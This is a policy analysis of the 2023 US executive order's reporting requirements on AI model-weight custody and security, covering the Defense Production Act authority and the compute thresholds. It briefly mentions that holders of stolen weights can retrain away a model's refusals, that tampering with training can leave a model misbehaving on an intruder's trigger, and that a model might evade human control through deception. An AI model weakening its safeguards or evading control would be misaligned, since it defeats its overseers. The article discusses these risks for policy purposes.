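# Model weight custody and security reporting under the 2023 US executive order on AI

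## Why the 2023 order asked about model weights

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence (AI) on October 30, 2023, and President Donald Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025. Section 4.2(a) directed the Department of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government. The reports had to cover who owned a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), who held them, and how the company guarded them. Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ran one mandatory survey of companies and proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports, but never finalized the rule.

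The order covered many subjects, including hiring and healthcare. This section explains why it also covered the custody of model weights, a particular kind of computer file.

### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

A large AI model consists of a fairly compact design, called its architecture, and a very large set of numbers, called weights. The architecture fixes which calculations the computer performs and in what order, and the weights determine what comes out. A training process sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly against huge quantities of text or other data until the outputs are good. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text of the order, defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs".

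A model's weights cost far more to produce than to use. In a study of how to prevent weight theft, the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These prices date from 2024, but the argument depends only on the gap between them. Rebuilding a frontier model requires data, computing power and research know-how, while someone who has copied the weights needs a way to pay for running the model and its architecture, which RAND thought an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights.

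Someone who obtains a copy of a model's weights can avoid most of the developer's safeguards. When customers use a model through its developer's service, their requests go to the developer's machines, where the company can filter them, keep logs and close accounts. The developer can do none of this when someone runs a copy on other hardware. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and that training is part of the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can weaken the refusals with further training. The order allows for this in its definition of the models of concern, which it calls "dual-use foundation models". These are roughly large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model meets the definition even if users receive it with technical safeguards attached.

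A leak is also permanent, because the developer cannot recall copies once they are circulating. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. It cited press reports about the leak of a Meta language model in March 2023, seven months before Biden signed the order, and of a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

Weights are unusually easy to ask about, though they are not the only thing worth stealing from an AI company. A thief who took its research methods might save years of work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers. The files are also large, terabytes for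 frontier models by RAND's estimate, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or block. A firm with hundreds of researchers should therefore be able to say who has its weights, even if it can't say exactly who has the know-how.

### Theft, sabotage and lost copies

In 2023, officials warned most often about theft. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from the AI policy research group GovAI, records warnings from Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US cyberspace ambassador, that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. The White House adviser Anne Neuberger said the government had already given the main laboratories cybersecurity briefings.

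The theft of model weights was still a concern in 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report of December 4, 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below the third of five levels on RAND's scale for protecting weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a state. Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. However, in its own risk report from August, Anthropic had said its safeguards did not then cover state attackers with novel chains of software exploits.

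Sabotage of training differs from weight theft because the developer loses no file. An intruder who tampers with the data or code during a training run could leave the developer with a model that passes its tests but fails or misbehaves in conditions the intruder chose. Securing the finished weights afterwards would not undo the damage. RAND called model integrity important but left it outside the scope of its study of weight theft. Integrity mattered to the government because the military and its suppliers might come to depend on these models. In the proposed reporting rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), BIS wrote that hostile actors could disable or manipulate a model, and that the government could hardly rely on one without knowing how well it would withstand attack.

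A company can also lose track of its model weights without any intruder. A model in daily use has copies on the machines that trained it, in backups, and on the servers that handle customer requests. Some of those machines may belong to a cloud provider, and a business partner may hold a copy under contract. The company with legal title to the weights may therefore not be the only one able to run them, and its security measures may not cover every copy. A government that knew only how well one firm guarded its own servers would not know where else to look. This is why the order asked about "ownership and possession", or custody for short, as well as protection.

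RAND's study points out that guarding particular copies of a model's weights has no further value once the developer has published them. Whether to publish is a separate decision, and section 4.2(a) did not forbid publication.

### The July 2023 commitments

On July 21, 2023, three months before the order, Biden hosted Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments. The accompanying fact sheet, reproduced in the AGORA policy archive as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described weights as "the most essential part of an AI system". The companies agreed that weights should be released only intentionally and after the company has considered the security risks. The administration also announced in the fact sheet that it was already preparing an executive order.

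The third commitment dealt with weights. Under the text in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), each company promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders, so as to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". More concretely, it would

- limit access to the people whose jobs required it;
- run a program to detect insider threats, on a par with the protection of its most valuable trade secrets;
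- store the weights and work with them in a suitably secure environment.

The promise was a reasonable, if loose, description of decent practice, but its scope was narrower than the headlines suggested. It applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, and the text named GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the models that set that bar. It therefore excluded the weights of GPT-4 itself, perhaps the most attractive target in the industry that summer. Eight more companies signed a revised version in September 2023, which is preserved in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). That version covered only models more advanced than the signatory's own existing best, so a weaker developer could no longer avoid the promise by trailing the leaders.

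The commitments left a larger gap in what outsiders could check. The companies promised to publish reports on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety test results, and to work toward sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. But nothing obliged a company to tell the government, even in private, how it stored its weights, how many people could access them or where the copies were. The White House described the package as "only a first step" toward binding obligations.

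Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later measured how much an outsider could learn from the companies' own published material up to the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched that material for evidence on each. Sixteen companies had signed by then, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. Weight security scored lowest of the eight commitments, averaging 17% against 53% for the commitments overall. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic gave public evidence of a program against insider threats.

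A zero here means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It does not show that a company left its weights unguarded. The companies had never promised to publish this information, and a detailed public account of how a firm protects its weights would help a thief. Some signatories largely did not develop their own models and had little to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge all of this, but their result does show that a reader of the public record could not tell a well-guarded company from a careless one. There is also little sign that the government was learning more through voluntary channels. The researchers found evidence of only two of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, sharing non-public information with it, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

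The best argument for compulsory, confidential reporting is that a company can tell a government office things it could not safely put on its website. BIS treated the answers as confidential. Reporting gives the government more information, but that does not by itself make model weights secure.

### What section 4.2(a)(i) required

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The companies had to supply it "on an ongoing basis". Section 4.2(a)(i) has three clauses.

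**Clause A** covers any current or planned work on training, developing or producing such models, including the physical and cybersecurity protections that keep the training process intact "against sophisticated threats". The part about protections addresses the worry about sabotage.

Clause B covers who owns and possesses the model weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protect them. Theft and lost copies both fall under it.

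**Clause C** covered the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing for a model's flaws and dangerous capabilities, and the steps a company had taken in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on four subjects: lowering the barrier to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

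Officials needed the answers under clause C to judge whether the protection reported under clause B was proportionate, because clause C gives some idea of how much harm a stolen copy could do. Section 4.2(a)(ii) also required the owners of very large computing clusters to report their location and total computing power.

Section 4.2(a) required companies to describe the security measures they had taken but set no minimum standard, so a developer with poor security could comply in full by describing it accurately. Elsewhere in the order, Biden directed NIST to develop guidelines for secure AI development, but the reporting duty did not oblige anyone to follow them. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data*, a news report on the signing, says the order "codifies" the July commitments. For weights, that is wrong, or at least too generous. The July text contained protective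 measures but no duty to report on them, while the order made reporting compulsory and left the measures to the companies.

BIS later wrote in the Federal Register that the security information would help the government determine which models were secure enough to build into products essential to national defense, and whether it needed to act to prevent theft or misuse. Any such action would have required another authority or a later rule.

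### Timeline

- **October 30, 2023.** Biden signs Executive Order 14110. The 90 days for Commerce begin.
- **January 26, 2024.** BIS issues its mandatory survey to companies that it has identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.
- **September 11, 2024.** BIS publishes its proposed rule for quarterly reports on AI models and computing clusters.
- **October 11, 2024.** The period for public comment on the proposed rule closes.
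- **January 20, 2025.** Trump rescinds the order on the first day of his second term. The voluntary commitments of 2023, as Wang and colleagues point out, are not undone.
- **June 2, 2026.** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models, and it rules out reading that section as authority for mandatory licensing.

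## The Defense Production Act power used to compel reports

An executive order tells federal agencies what to do, but a president needs a law that lets him make private companies answer questions. For the AI reporting requirement in section 4.2(a), Biden used section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a power in Title VII to collect information. People mostly know the Act for stronger powers, which the requirement did not use. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, and that Title III lets him expand production with loans, purchases and subsidies.

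### From Congress to BIS

The authority reached BIS in stages.

1. Congress gave it to the president. The official text of section 705 is the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The president may demand information and reports, make people keep records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may do this as far as he thinks necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act.
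2. President Barack Obama delegated the authority to the Department of Commerce in Executive Order 13603 of March 16, 2012.
3. Commerce passed it on internally to BIS.
4. BIS set out how it would use the power in a regulation, 15 CFR Part 702, which took effect in August 2015. The Federal Register (2015) carries the text along with BIS's explanation.

BIS had the power to send compulsory surveys before Biden's October 2023 order and kept it after Trump rescinded the order. Section 4.2(a) of the order directed Commerce to use this power on AI developers and specified which subjects to ask about.

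Section 705 once mentioned only the enforcement and administration of the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power includes "the authority to obtain information in order to perform industry studies", meaning studies of how well US industry can support the national defense. BIS and its predecessors had run compulsory surveys under the older wording since the mid-1980s, and BIS treats the amendment as a clarification. The amendment matters for AI because it makes studying an industry a legitimate use of the Act even when no contract or subsidy is planned.

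Congress also requires that, before BIS sends a survey, a competent official define its scope and purpose and BIS make sure that no federal or other responsible agency can already supply adequate and authoritative data. The second condition was easy to meet for model weights, since the government seems to have had little data beyond what companies chose to share. The White House's Office of Management and Budget also reviews the surveys, and a company may ignore one that lacks a valid control number from that office.

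Under Part 702, BIS may survey anyone with a direct or indirect link to the industry under study, even a supplier several transactions removed from the final product. It could therefore question a cloud provider that stored a developer's weights as well as the developer. A non-disclosure agreement between the two would not excuse either from answering, because that duty overrides private contracts. BIS also treats a response as inadequate if it gives totals when BIS asked for specifics. However, BIS may exempt a company that has been in business for less than a year, which could include a new, well-funded AI laboratory.

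### Penalties and confidentiality

If a company ignores a survey, BIS can issue a subpoena. If it still refuses, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress last raised the maximum fine in 1992, from $1,000. The fine is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the court order and the prospect of prison put more pressure on a large developer.

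Section 705 would also have let officials inspect premises and question staff under oath, which might have helped them check whether a company's account of its security was true. Biden's order called only for information, reports and records.

Section 705(d) bars officials from publishing or disclosing information that the president deems confidential, or for which the company requests confidential treatment, unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule risks the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer. BIS deems every survey response confidential, so companies need not request confidential treatment. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, now holds the president's power to lift the restriction.

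Section 705(d) governs disclosure but sets no standard for storing the answers. This gap matters for model weights because the answers would be at least as useful to a thief as a published account. "Confidential" is not a classification level here, since BIS expressly separated the term from the system for classified national security information. BIS was aware of the storage problem, and its proposed rule in the Federal Register called the AI data "extremely sensitive" and invited advice on how to collect and store it.

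Section 705(d) is also vague about sharing within government. A 1953 paragraph on the records of a price-control office barred disclosure to other federal agencies, with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department, but Congress removed it in 1992. The remaining text has no express rule on, for example, whether BIS may pass a company's answers to an intelligence agency.

### Why Commerce treated AI models as a defense matter

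To use the power to study industry, BIS had to show that AI developers were part of the industrial base that supports the national defense. It argued this in the preamble to the proposed rule. The Act defines national defense broadly, to include military and energy production, homeland security, space and directly related activities. Congress also stated in the Act that the international competitiveness of US industry affects its ability to support the national defense.

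BIS then reasoned from the customers. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers were using AI to make their equipment more accurate and maneuverable. Makers of satellites and radar used it to remove noise from signals, and cybersecurity firms used it to spot attacks faster. Dual-use foundation models could improve all of these products further. Other countries were working to build such models into their own defenses, so US suppliers would have to do the same to keep up. On this account the government needed to know

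- whether the models would be available, and so how many companies were developing them or had the hardware to do it;
- whether they were reliable, since an error in military equipment can kill someone;
- whether they were secure against attack;
- what adversaries might do with them, so that the defense industry could prepare.

BIS's examples support its claim about general-purpose models less than it wanted. It cited companies such as Shield AI, Raytheon and Northrop Grumman, whose products at the time were systems for piloting drones or interpreting sensor data. The claim about general-purpose models was a forecast, but it was a reasonable one in 2024, and a study of industrial capacity has to look ahead to be useful.

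This argument covers sabotage of a model more directly than theft of its weights. BIS justified its cybersecurity questions mainly by the risk of sabotage, which directly affects defense supply because a sabotaged model is a defective component. Theft does not in itself reduce what US industry can supply, since a developer whose weights have been copied still has a working model to sell to the Pentagon. BIS mentioned theft only when it discussed what adversaries might do with the models. Bringing theft under section 705 requires the additional claim that an adversary's gain is a loss to US defense, or that it erodes the competitiveness Congress cared about. Both claims are plausible, but they are less closely tied to a study of industrial capacity.

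BIS offered no separate argument for asking about custody. It included the question about ownership and possession because Biden's order required it. One plausible justification is that the Pentagon can hardly count on a vendor whose model belongs to another firm or is hosted on machines that someone else can switch off.

### The objection that Biden exceeded the Act

Ashley Mehra (2025) argued in *Executive Orders on AI* that section 4.2 went beyond what Congress had authorized. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, published the policy brief in January 2025. Mehra accepted that section 705 is worded broadly and would, on its face, give the president wide discretion to make AI developers report. But the president may use the power only to enforce or administer the Act, and she read the Act's purpose as ensuring that critical goods and services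 are available for national defense. Congress limited its definition of national defense to tangible matters such as military operations, energy production, critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness. She concluded that the president cannot use section 705 to demand reports on the general risks of a technology.

Mehra quotes the 2003 amendment but gives it little attention, basing her argument on the older words about enforcement and administration. Congress expressly included information for studies of industrial capability, and a study need not lead to an order or a purchase. She also objects that the order "targets abstract knowledge" when presidents have used the Act for production and supply. That would be a good objection to an order under Title I, but it is a poor one to section 705, whose only purpose is to gather knowledge. The remaining textual argument, that the study has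 to be about industry's capacity to support the national defense, is narrower but still important.

Mehra traces the Act's use from the Korean War to the pandemic. Truman and Eisenhower used it for defense contracts and minerals, Ford for the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Carter for synthetic fuels during the energy crisis. Trump used it for ventilators, and both he and Biden used it for vaccines. She considers some recent uses overreach too, including Trump's order to keep meat-processing plants open and Biden's order on infant formula. In her view, the proper uses all addressed a tangible need, usually in a crisis, whereas AI was not in short supply, and she cites market revenues of more than $214 billion in the year after the order.

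Nearly all of these cases involve directing production or paying for it. The list omits BIS's surveys, which have not required a crisis. In 2011 BIS questioned telecommunications companies about foreign-made equipment in their networks, and in January 2024 it began a survey of how American companies obtained older types of chip. The Trump administration has used the power in the same way. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026), BIS and the Pentagon are using section 705 to ask about 500 manufacturers why it is so slow and expensive to qualify 3D-printed parts for military use. Much like BIS's question about AI, this one concerns the adoption of a promising technology.

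Mehra's argument about purposes is stronger. Biden justified the order partly by citing fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and lost jobs, and she argues that these harms have no clear connection to national defense. She is right that section 705 would not support a study of bias in hiring software. However, the passages she quotes come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy, which apply to the whole document. The questions in section 4.2(a) concerned training, weights and tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons. These subjects at least arguably fall under homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

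She also suspected that the government wanted the information mainly to prepare future regulation. This is harder to dismiss, because BIS also proposed to ask for "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of models, a category broad enough to be useful to a regulator, and it wanted the answers partly to decide whether the government should act. But the same could be true of many industrial studies, which BIS conducts to recommend policy.

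On how a challenge might fare in court, Mehra relied on cases about other laws:

- In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), on Truman's seizure of steel mills, the Supreme Court did not simply accept a president's view of his own authority.
- *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) is the leading case on the major questions doctrine. Under it, courts hesitate to find that Congress has handed over a power of extraordinary economic or political significance.
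- In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), a federal appeals court looked for a clear "nexus" between an order of President Clinton's and the aims of the procurement law he had invoked.

Mehra acknowledged that courts have traditionally applied the major questions doctrine to agency regulations rather than executive orders, and that she had no dollar figures for the cost of complying. BIS had published an estimate of 5,000 hours a year for all the companies combined, roughly the working time of two or three employees. Even ten times that would be a small burden for companies of this size. AI's political significance is clearly greater, but requiring companies to answer questions is a modest use of power over it. The nexus requirement seems the more serious obstacle, and BIS's preamble reads like an attempt to satisfy it.

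No court appears to have ruled on section 4.2(a) before Trump rescinded the order, and Mehra cited no such ruling.

She wanted Trump to rewrite the order around specific foreign threats and tangible defense needs, which would leave considerable room for questions about weights. She thought courts would probably defer to him if he made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. The questions about protecting weights from theft are the part of section 4.2(a) that best fits that description. Her objection is therefore weakest against the requirement's questions about weights, even though BIS's own argument about theft was less developed than its argument about sabotage.

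Other critics object to the Act more generally. In *The Defense Production Act*, Colin Grabow (2026) writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that presidents of both parties have used the Act to subsidize favored industries under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". He mainly criticizes subsidies, but BIS relied on the same broad definition when it argued that the Act covered AI developers.

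### One study or permanent reporting

The step from a single survey to permanent reporting may have been the weakest point in the government's position, but Mehra says little about it. The January 2024 survey fitted BIS's established practice. BIS had described its surveys as "one-time exercises" in the Federal Register in 2015, and a 2025 Department of Commerce notice gives their frequency as "On Occasion". But the proposed rule would have required companies to report every quarter for as long as they trained models above the compute threshold.

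The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to collect the quarterly reports under the paperwork clearance that covers its ordinary surveys. When it sought to extend that clearance in 2025, it estimated 28,000 respondents and 8 to 14 hours for each response. The AI rule would have required much more work from each company. BIS estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year and thought that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds in 2024, which works out to more than 300 hours a year per company.

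The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would also have used the answers differently. On its page for a survey about drug ingredients, BIS assures recipients that their individual responses will not affect their eligibility for government funding. BIS wanted the AI answers partly to judge which models were fit for defense products, so a company that candidly described weak security might have lost business.

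Section 705 does not clearly settle whether BIS could require repeated reports. In BIS's favor, Congress let the president act "by regulation" and "require such reports and the keeping of such records", with no limit on how often. The leading models change every few months, so a study based on one set of answers would soon be out of date. Against BIS, the 2003 amendment covers "industry studies", and a study normally ends, whereas a series of reports with no final assessment expected starts to look like supervision. Officials must also define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins, but the proposed rule let BIS add questions beyond the listed topics.

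Based on the Act's text, the 2024 survey was probably lawful. The quarterly reporting rule was defensible but much more open to legal challenge. That rule never became part of the regulations. It would have been section 702.7, but Part 702 still ends at section 702.6 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

### The Anthropic dispute

In early 2026, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was considering using the DPA against Anthropic in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. Section 705 lets the government obtain information, but to make a company supply a product, the government would need Title I. Whether Title I would let it dictate the terms on which a company supplies an AI model is a harder question than whether BIS may require companies to answer a survey. The dispute lends some support to BIS's 2024 forecast, since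 the military evidently wanted a general-purpose model enough for officials to consider compulsion.

Congress may narrow Title I. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would let the president use Title I's priority powers only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026.

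### Whether section 705 is still in force

On December 5, 2026, Section 705 was in force but due to expire in less than a week. Most of the Act has always had an expiry date, so Congress has to keep renewing it. The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. It lapsed again when Congress missed the deadline of September 30, 2025. A law passed that November extended it to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Congress then extended it to September 30, 2026, in the annual defense authorization act, according to the 2026 update of that report.

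The Act now expires on December 11, 2026, under a stopgap spending law whose bill text appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the stopgap on August 8 and the House on September 1, and that it became law that week. Agencies have continued to use the Act since then, for the November survey on 3D printing and for the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a Title I rule that the department scheduled for publication on December 4. H.R. 7688 would extend the Act to September 30, 2031, but in August it had no companion bill in the Senate.

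If the Act lapses again, it will be unclear whether section 705 still applies. Congress exempted four sections of the Act from expiry, but not section 705. Yet section 705 allows the president to collect information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". A company could argue that this two-year extension expires with the rest of the section. The government could reply that Congress must have meant the extension to have some effect. A lapse would not protect a company that had already refused to answer, because under section 706 the government can still sue or prosecute over violations from before the Act expired.

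## Which models and companies had to report

The order contained two tests for which AI models came under the reporting requirement. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" by what the model can do, and it set interim "technical conditions" based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In practice, the compute test was the one that mattered, because a developer can count operations before a model exists.

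### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

Under section 3(k) of the White House text, a dual-use foundation model is an AI model that

- has learned from broad data;
- generally uses self-supervision, which means learning by predicting parts of the training data (the next word of a text, for instance) without human labels;
- contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that include its weights;
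- is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- performs at a high level, or "could be easily modified" to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. Or it might evade human control through deception or obfuscation.

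A developer can check the first four conditions fairly easily. The fifth, which concerns dangerous capabilities, is vague. The order does not define a high level of performance, specify who should measure it, or limit how much work an "easy" modification may take. Two competent people could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model qualified. The word "potential" in section 4.2(a) helped a little, because a company could report on a potential dual-use foundation model without conceding that it had built one.

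### The compute thresholds

Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary defined them, the thresholds in the order applied. BIS's proposed rule of September 2024 kept the main threshold and changed several others.

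| | Interim conditions in the order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Over 10^26 operations in training | Over 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Over 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster: peak speed for AI training | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Computing cluster: networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
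| Computing cluster: location | A single datacenter | No condition |

The number 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Both integer and floating-point operations counted toward the threshold (floating-point numbers are how computers represent decimals), so a developer could not avoid it by changing the number format.

The threshold for biology models was a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason, but presumably a model of DNA or protein sequences could help someone make a dangerous pathogen at a much smaller scale than a general chatbot could. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) estimate that training with 10^23 operations costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which a university laboratory could afford. BIS left these models to a separate survey, which kept small biology groups out of quarterly reporting and allowed BIS to say in the Federal Register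 that every affected entity was a well-resourced technology company.

The definition and the computing threshold also cover different models in biology. A model that only predicts protein sequences probably fails the definition because it is hardly "applicable across a wide range of contexts", yet the order set its lower threshold for this kind of model.

The networking condition exists because the chips training a large model must constantly exchange results, so poorly connected machines can't do the job. The order and the proposed rule both say "transitively connected", meaning that any machine can reach any other through a chain of fast links. Raising the speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s would have exempted clusters with slower networks. Dropping the single-datacenter condition would have covered more clusters, because under the order a company could have avoided reporting by splitting its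 machines between two neighboring buildings. The phrase "without sparsity" excludes the doubled top speed that chip makers often advertise, which a chip reaches only when half the numbers in part of a calculation are zeros.

### A model just over the line

A common rule of thumb for the compute needed to train a language model is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the tokens are those in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which gives two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which gives four more.

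Take a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 17 trillion tokens of training data (1.7 × 10^13):

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26

This trillion-parameter model is 2% over the threshold. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these only the active parameters go into the formula. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters on each token, it would need ten times as much data to reach the same total.

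For a model this close to the reporting threshold, the counting method can determine whether a company has to report. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition in one step. The proposed rule counts that step as two operations, consistent with industry convention. The order had not specified how to count it, so a company that counted each combined step once would have calculated 5.1 × 10^25 operations for the same model and reported nothing.

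Other questions about how to count compute stayed open. The proposed rule defined training to include both the main run, called pre-training, and later fine-tuning, but did not expressly specify whether a developer had to add the stages together. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, discussed below, Epoch AI also asks whether, when a large model generates training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger. The trade association CCIA (2024) asked BIS to ensure relative consistency in how companies measured compute, and suggested drawing on principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

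### A cluster at the threshold

A computing cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. No cluster sustains its peak speed, because chips spend much of their time idle until data or results from other chips arrive. A reasonable assumption for a large training run is 40% of peak speed, which extends the run to 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

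Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip when Biden signed the order, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. A cluster at the threshold would contain about 100,000 of them. The chip is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so about 50,000 would reach the threshold at that precision. Neither the order nor the proposed regulation specified which precision to use, so the owner of a 70,000-chip cluster could have argued that it was above or below the threshold.

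The model and cluster thresholds are independent. A company with 25,000 H100s, well under the cluster threshold, could still train a reportable model in about four months. A cloud provider with 100,000 suitably networked chips would have to report the cluster even if it never trained a model of its own. A hundred H100s could train a biology model at 10^23 operations in 29 days.

Clusters have since grown well past this size. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI (updated November 5, 2026), lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI datacenter, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, about 15 times the threshold. If the whole site trained one model at 40% of peak speed, it would pass 10^26 operations in about two days.

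### Who counted as a "covered U.S. person"

Section 4.2(a)(i) of the order applied simply to "companies". BIS drew the boundary in its proposed rule with the term "covered U.S. person", which included

- US citizens and lawful permanent residents;
- entities organized under US law, including their foreign branches;
- any individual located in the United States.

BIS also defined "company" to include academic institutions, research centers and other organized groups, whether or not they sought a profit. The list did not include developers incorporated abroad, even if they rented American datacenters, but it did include any subsidiaries they incorporated in the United States. Section 4.2(c) of Biden's order separately directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report training runs by customers who were foreign persons. Under the interim conditions for those reports,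 the model had to both take more than 10^26 operations to train and be trained on a cluster at the order's threshold.

A covered person had to notify BIS if it was carrying out a training run above the threshold or acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large enough cluster, or if it planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions. The proposed trigger was a training run for "any AI model" and didn't mention dangerous capabilities. The definition of a dual-use foundation model reappeared only in the questions. A company training a very large but harmless video model would therefore have had to notify BIS, even though it might have had little to report about dual-use models.

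Companies had to report if they trained a reportable model or had a large computing cluster, but holding a model's weights did not trigger the requirement. A business partner with a full copy of a reportable model on a modest set of servers would not have had to report, nor would a company that bought the weights outright or adapted them with a small amount of further training. BIS would have had to learn about those copies from the developer or use its general survey power to ask the holders.

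The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of the think tank ITIF, objected that questions about ownership and possession fit open-source projects badly, because contributors often work informally, across borders and without a clear owner. That fairly describes many open-source projects, but few of them could assemble 100,000 chips for a month. The open-source projects most likely to reach 10^26 operations belong to large companies that publish their weights. These companies can easily say who owns a model, but they can't say who possesses the weights once they are public.

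### Mostly a duty to report plans

In its September 2024 proposal, BIS wrote that the order's threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing a dataset that Rahman and colleagues had released that April. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, a wide range for an agency that had already surveyed the industry that January.

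The well-known models of the period were below the reporting threshold, according to Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, which estimates compute from what developers disclose. The list puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold, and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25. Epoch calculated the Llama figure from the number of parameters and the size of the dataset.

Almost no finished model exceeded the threshold, so the reporting duty fell mainly on planned training runs, which the order and the proposed rule both covered. Clause A, on the security of training, applied to those plans, but clause B, on the ownership, possession and protection of model weights, had nothing to cover until a model was trained. On a strict reading of the thresholds, clause B applied to few if any finished models while the order was in force. GPT-4's weights, which the July 2023 commitments had also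 left out, fell below the threshold.

### Models that have crossed the threshold since

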